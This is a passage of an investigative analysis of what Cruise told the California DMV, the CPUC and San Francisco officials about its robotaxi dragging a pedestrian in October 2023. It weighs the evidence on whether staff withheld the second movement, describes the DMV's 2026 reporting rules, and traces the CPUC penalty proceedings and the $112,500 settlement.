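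Cruise publicly disputed the DMV's account of the video. At 10:49 a.m., 21 minutes after the DMV emailed its decision, Vogt published a blog post that acknowledged the dragging and said Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". In Vice's *California DMV Suspends Cruise's Self-Driving Car License After Pedestrian Injury*, a spokesperson said Cruise had shown the DMV the full video on October 3 and "played it multiple times". She told CalMatters (2023) that the DMV had later requested a copy, "which we provided to them". The DMV replied that it stood by its order.

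Only NHTSA received a copy of the video on October 3. The DMV got one on October 13, after asking for it, and the CPUC got one on October 19. Many of the spokesperson's colleagues believed that the DMV had seen the whole video, and she may have believed it too. But Cruise staff already knew about the connection trouble, which her statements did not mention.

Cruise could contest the DMV's orders by requesting a hearing. It had five days to request one on the deployment permit, which the DMV would then have to hold within 21 days, and 60 days to request one on the testing permit. Neither request would have paused the suspension, and Cruise appears to have made neither. The newsletter article *Cruise Control* reported that the company had five days to appeal and "instead" halted driverless operations nationwide. Quinn Emanuel, writing after both deadlines had passed, described the conditions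 for reinstatement but mentioned no hearing. One condition was that Cruise explain in detail why it had not at first shared "complete and unedited incident data".

There was no hearing, so nobody questioned the officials under oath about what they had seen. The DMV has not published its own records either. When a 404 Media journalist requested its emails and reports on the crash, the agency confirmed that it had some but withheld them as licensing investigation files (correspondence in Koebler 2023, *Cruise incident*). Any notes the officials took on October 3 would be the obvious way to check Cruise's notes.

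### Whether Cruise meant to deceive the DMV

Quinn Emanuel's main argument against intent is that Cruise gave the same video to other agencies. Cruise uploaded the Full Video to NHTSA that afternoon, played it repeatedly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, and answered their questions about the movement. The firm thought it "implausible" that Cruise would give the recording to one regulator while hiding it from another, especially as agencies talk to each other. The DMV did learn of the movement from another agency. Bleich made much the same point to colleagues on October 24.

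The argument is sound as it applies to Cruise's plan for the video. Cruise had decided before the DMV meeting to show NHTSA the Full Video, although the upload and the city briefing both came after the meeting. Anyone who meant to conceal the dragging from the DMV would have had to expect that nobody at NHTSA would ever mention it.

It is a much weaker defense of what Cruise did after the meeting. One interviewee told the firm that a Cruise attendee had expressed relief afterward, saying "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". A second interviewee had heard from the same source that the attendee said something like "phew, DMV didn't notice" and "we dodged a bullet". In a text message that November, another employee wrote that he had heard a participant say they were lucky the DMV had not noticed the dragging. He later clarified that he had not heard the remark directly, but described relief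 as "the general consensus" about the meeting.

All of this is hearsay, and Quinn Emanuel correctly reasoned that relief afterward does not prove intent to deceive "in the first instance". The remarks also help Cruise in the dispute over the video, because "didn't notice" implies that the dragging was visible. But if the remarks are accurate, at least one person at the briefing knew that the DMV had come away without a fact it needed, and was glad of it. Shortly after noon that day, engineers presented their analysis of the pullover to Vogt, West, the deputy general counsel and the vice president of global government affairs. Quinn Emanuel found that staff should then have called the DMV back, but nobody did.

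Cruise's leaders were unsure whether the omission was deliberate. After the suspension, Vogt wrote that he was struggling with his team's failure to volunteer the second movement and that "a bad judgement call must have been made". Bleich replied that he did not know of any deliberate decision by the briefers. He had also asked what they had shared and when, and complained that in their answers "details are left out", adding, "I don't know if this is deliberate." The evidence suggests that Cruise planned to disclose the dragging by video but then failed to correct the record, and that at least some employees may have knowingly chosen not to correct it.

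### The DMV's 2026 rules

The DMV's 2023 collision-reporting rule did not cover this crash because the Cruise car was operating under its deployment permit. The rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, gave companies ten days to report a collision, but only for cars operating under testing permits. The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, which *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes as expanding collision reporting.

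Companies with deployment permits must now send the DMV the full crash report they file with NHTSA, on NHTSA's timetable. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also allows the agency to demand supporting material such as video. The provision's examples cover the 30 seconds before a collision, not a pullover afterward, but the list is not exhaustive. The DMV can also issue a "Preliminary Information Notice" requiring photographs, video and a description of an incident, with a shorter deadline after a serious injury. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the reporting duties overlap with NHTSA's.

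The DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. It can now also suspend a permit, normally with 30 days' notice, if a company includes incorrect or misleading information in any submission or fails to answer a request on time. These duties apply to written reports and to answers the DMV asks for, so a company could still play a video at a briefing and wait for questions. If the rules had applied in October 2023, the DMV would have received Cruise's first report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging.

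## The San Francisco briefings and the call to the Public Utilities Commission

Cruise spoke to three other groups of officials on October 3. The director of systems integrity, who had the connection trouble at the NHTSA and DMV meetings, also played the Full Video for the Mayor's Office that morning and for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials that afternoon. Between those briefings, a government affairs manager phoned the CPUC, and that call led to a $112,500 penalty. The city briefings are useful mainly as evidence of what people could make out in the video.

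### The Mayor's Office call

A Cruise employee contacted the mayor's transportation adviser at about 12:45 a.m. and offered a briefing. Later that morning the director and the vice president of global government affairs met the adviser by videoconference, and the director shared the Full Video on his screen.

The Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed puts this call at 9:05 a.m. in its main text and at 10:05 in its timeline, which Luu summarizes. The later time fits the other records. At 9:05 the director was in the preparation meeting for NHTSA, where a colleague's notes record his answers, and a call at 10:05 would have left him 25 minutes before the NHTSA briefing.

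If the call was at 10:05, the director had recently discussed the second movement with the deputy general counsel, who thought Cruise would have to explain it. He also knew before the NHTSA call that his home connection was unreliable, but he still presented to NHTSA and the DMV himself.

He played the video twice for the adviser, with connection trouble, after a colleague had described the crash in general terms. Neither he nor the vice president remembered any discussion of the Cruise car's movement or the dragging. The vice president said the adviser reacted visibly when the Nissan hit the woman and noticed the Cruise car move again, but asked nothing about the dragging. Her claim about what the adviser noticed is hard to assess without the adviser's account. The Mayor's Office did not ask for more information.

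The vice president told the firm that she had not known of the dragging, that she first noticed the second movement during this call, and that she did not see the car drag anyone. She didn't ask the director about it afterward because she had another call and then the DMV meeting. Cruise's records list her among the attendees at the 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting, where the director had raised the dragging, but more than 100 people were on that call and she could have missed it. If her account is right, she saw the car move despite the faulty connection but did not realize what had happened to the woman underneath.

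At 12:13 p.m., soon after the DMV meeting, she asked the deputy general counsel for her thoughts on it. According to Luu's transcript of the exchange, the lawyer replied that her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in" that the car had moved after rolling over the pedestrian. Cruise had not yet phoned the CPUC or briefed the city agencies, so there was time to tell the colleagues who would be speaking to them. Quinn Emanuel found that nobody in government affairs warned the two team members who were about to join the city briefing.

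### The city agencies' briefing

Cruise staff disagreed about whether to show the city any video. Senior government affairs staff regarded the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) as a frequent public adversary and feared that it would leak to the press. Estrada wrote that one of its officials was "only capable of looking for fault on us". Others argued for showing the Full Video, which they had not watched and did not know showed the dragging, and Cruise showed it.

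The briefing is weaker evidence of good faith because the staff who argued for playing the video can't have meant to disclose something they didn't know it showed. It is better evidence about the director, who did know.

The team held no preparation meeting. Its agenda linked to the Full Video and included a complaint about the Fire Department's statement that morning, which had left out the Nissan. Staff also planned to bring up a police official's remark that Cruise's involvement was "secondary or incidental". The agenda did not mention the second movement.

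The videoconference began at 3:30 p.m. with four people from Cruise and four from the city, and this time the video played properly. A Fire Department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked for a replay. The director played the recording as many as half a dozen times. One official asked Cruise to confirm that the video showed the car moving while the woman was under it, and Cruise did. The director reportedly explained that the car had been pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. The officials asked again whether the car had stopped and then continued driving, and Cruise again said yes. An SFMTA official also pointed out the second movement.

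Two of the four Cruise attendees were watching the Full Video for the first time. One remembered thinking "what the hell, why is the car moving again" and told Quinn Emanuel that this was "not a small action you don't notice". The other described the moment as a "jolt of lightning".

These first-time viewers' recollections don't quite support Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that they could understand from the video alone that the car had dragged the woman. The first employee knew that someone was under the car but did not recall seeing the dragging, only the car stopping and starting again. The car's movement seems obvious in an uninterrupted viewing, but viewers have to infer the dragging or ask about it. The city officials needed replays and a direct question to be sure.

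The comparison with the DMV meeting is limited because both employees gave their accounts after the second movement had become notorious, which may have sharpened their memories. The Fire Department had also used heavy rescue tools to free the woman the night before, so its official had good reason to study how she ended up under the car. Even so, the reactions strengthen the case that the state officials did not see the whole recording.

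The city's questions should have prompted Cruise to check what the other agencies had understood. Its crisis managers met at 6:05 p.m., but Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone there asked whether the regulators knew about the dragging. The next day, Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told Forbes about the dragging. He may have heard about it from someone at the briefing, but the Quinn Emanuel report does not identify his source.

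### Two accounts of the CPUC call

The government affairs manager who phoned the CPUC had also taken the notes at the DMV meeting. He texted a CPUC analyst at 12:46 a.m. to report "an incident last night", adding that Cruise was still gathering the facts. The analyst replied at 7:55 a.m., inviting him to call, and he called at about 12:30 p.m. He used Cruise's approved talking points, which did not mention the pullover maneuver or the dragging.

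Ashlyn Kong, the CPUC's lead analyst on driverless cars, described the call in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023). Kong already knew of the crash from news reports. According to Kong, the manager said that the car immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance after the collision. He did not disclose the second movement, and he "did not show, or offer to share any video footage".

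The manager told Quinn Emanuel that he offered to play the Full Video, warning that it could be difficult to watch, and that the analyst declined. He remembered that the analyst's questions were about whether the car had a passenger, which it did not.

Quinn Emanuel thought that two internal exchanges gave the manager's account "some corroboration" because they came before any dispute between Cruise and the CPUC. That is strictly true, since Kong signed the declaration on November 8 and the CPUC opened its case on December 1. But Cruise's trouble with the DMV began earlier, and the same people were dealing with both agencies.

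| Message | What staff wrote | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 10, 7:32 p.m. | A lawyer wanted to confirm that Cruise had screen-shared with the CPUC. The vice president replied, "we offered but did not screen share" | Forbes had reported the dragging, and the DMV had asked for a full video about three and a half hours earlier |
| October 24, 9:51 a.m. | The vice president asked whether Cruise had proactively shared the video. The manager replied, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer" | The DMV had accused Cruise of withholding the video, and Cruise knew a suspension was likely |

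The vice president's October 10 comment is better evidence of the offer than the manager's October 24 message. When she wrote it, the DMV had asked for footage but had not yet accused Cruise of withholding anything, and she had no obvious reason to invent an offer to a different agency. However, Quinn Emanuel describes the call as between the manager and the analyst, so she presumably learned of the offer from him. She also wrote that the analyst "did not request" a screen share, which is weaker than saying the analyst refused one. In the October 24 message, the manager was repeating his own account on a morning when Cruise badly needed evidence of openness.

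The manager probably did say something about a video, perhaps so casually that the analyst did not take it as an offer. The messages can't establish what the analyst heard, and they have no bearing on the other part of Kong's statement, that the manager described the car as stopping immediately. Quinn Emanuel discussed only what the manager left out, not this description, which closely resembles the misleading "complete stop" line that Cruise was giving reporters that day.

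Vogt published his claim of proactive sharing 58 minutes after the October 24 exchange began. The manager had just contradicted that claim with respect to the CPUC, which also hurts Cruise.

### From the data request to the order

On October 5, the CPUC's enforcement branch asked Cruise for information about the crash, including any video, by October 19. Cruise followed its standard practice of answering such requests on the due date, although it had given NHTSA the same recording on October 3.

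The day before the deadline, the CPUC's licensing staff held their monthly meeting with Cruise. Kong asked whether there was any other relevant information about the crash. The manager said that Cruise would provide a video with its reply but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel wrote that there was "no indication" that the CPUC's staff asked about the dragging, which is consistent with Kong's question because it was more general. But the manager already knew what a regulator would consider relevant, because two days earlier he had phoned a DMV official, who complained that Cruise had not gone over the end of the video.

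Cruise's reply on October 19 included the Full Video. Cruise wrote that the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition "by pulling out of the lane" before its final stop, but did not mention that the woman was underneath. Quinn Emanuel found the answer incomplete. The reply is harder to excuse than the omissions on October 3, because Cruise had two weeks to write it and both NHTSA and the DMV had already complained about the same omission.

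On December 1, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered Cruise to show why it should not face a penalty (*Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC*, 2023). The CPUC alleged that Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days and then misled the public about its cooperation. It relied mainly on its Rule 1.1, under which anyone doing business with the agency agrees never to mislead it "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". The CPUC maintained that leaving out essential facts could break the rule even without intent to mislead, so on its reading, Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish intent was no defense.

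Another of the CPUC's grounds looks weaker. A 2020 CPUC decision required driverless operators to send the commission every report the DMV's regulations called for, but the DMV's collision-reporting rule did not cover this crash. The CPUC reasoned that Cruise had still broken the DMV's reporting requirements, citing the "act or omission" provision in the DMV's testing-permit order. That provision is a ground for suspension and does not itself require a report.

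One statute allowed penalties of up to $100,000 per offense, with each day counting separately. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) put the potential total at around $1.5 million, which equals 15 days at that rate. Another provision, specific to passenger carriers, allowed up to $7,500.

### The hearing and the settlement

On January 5, 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to give the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) more data about collisions and about cars that stopped in traffic. It also asked to use the agency's mediation program. In the *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), Judge Robert Mason denied the request for mediation because Cruise was the only party to the case and would be "negotiating against and with itself". He postponed the evidentiary hearing, scheduled a hearing on the settlement instead, and told Cruise to explain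 why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, agreed to that figure at the hearing on February 6, "in order to put this matter behind us". According to Local News Matters, Mason established that Cruise should have disclosed the dragging to its regulators. He compared the company to Eddie Haskell, a television character who smiled while telling half the truth. A Quinn Emanuel lawyer agreed under questioning that an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators had spread throughout Cruise. Mason also doubted Cruise's argument that a settlement would avoid long litigation, saying "the facts are pretty much straightforward", but Glidden wanted credit for the investigation that had made the facts clear.

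In comments filed on February 29, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) objected to the deal. It argued that the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports were not an accurate or complete account of the crash and its aftermath, and that the CPUC should not rely solely on reports Cruise had commissioned. It wanted the CPUC to gather more evidence and improve the terms, or else hold the original hearing. It also asked for standards on handing over complete video and audio, and for an acknowledgment of what had happened.

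The SFMTA objected to Quinn Emanuel's use of the city briefing as evidence of good faith. The objection carries some weight because an SFMTA official attended the briefing, but the agency did not give its own account of the meeting or deny that Cruise had shown the second movement and answered questions about it. Its broader complaint was stronger, because Quinn Emanuel had interviewed no officials and a hearing would have let the CPUC question Cruise's representatives under oath about the disputed phone call.

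Mason approved the modified settlement on June 20, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024). Cruise replied to the city's comments on March 6, which The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* mistakenly gives as the settlement date. SFist reported that the CPUC declined to conduct the independent investigation that the SFMTA had sought. Mason reasoned that approval would free staff to oversee Cruise instead of engaging in "potentially protracted litigation", an argument he had doubted in February.

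Kachwala and Shepardson of Reuters reported that Cruise also agreed to provide collision reports for crashes in California, and that the CPUC described $112,500 as the maximum penalty allowed. That was the limit under the $7,500 provision for passenger carriers. The $100,000 statute applies to public utilities where the law provides no other penalty, which may be why Mason did not use it. The 15-day count ended when Cruise delivered the video, even though its written reply still omitted the dragging.
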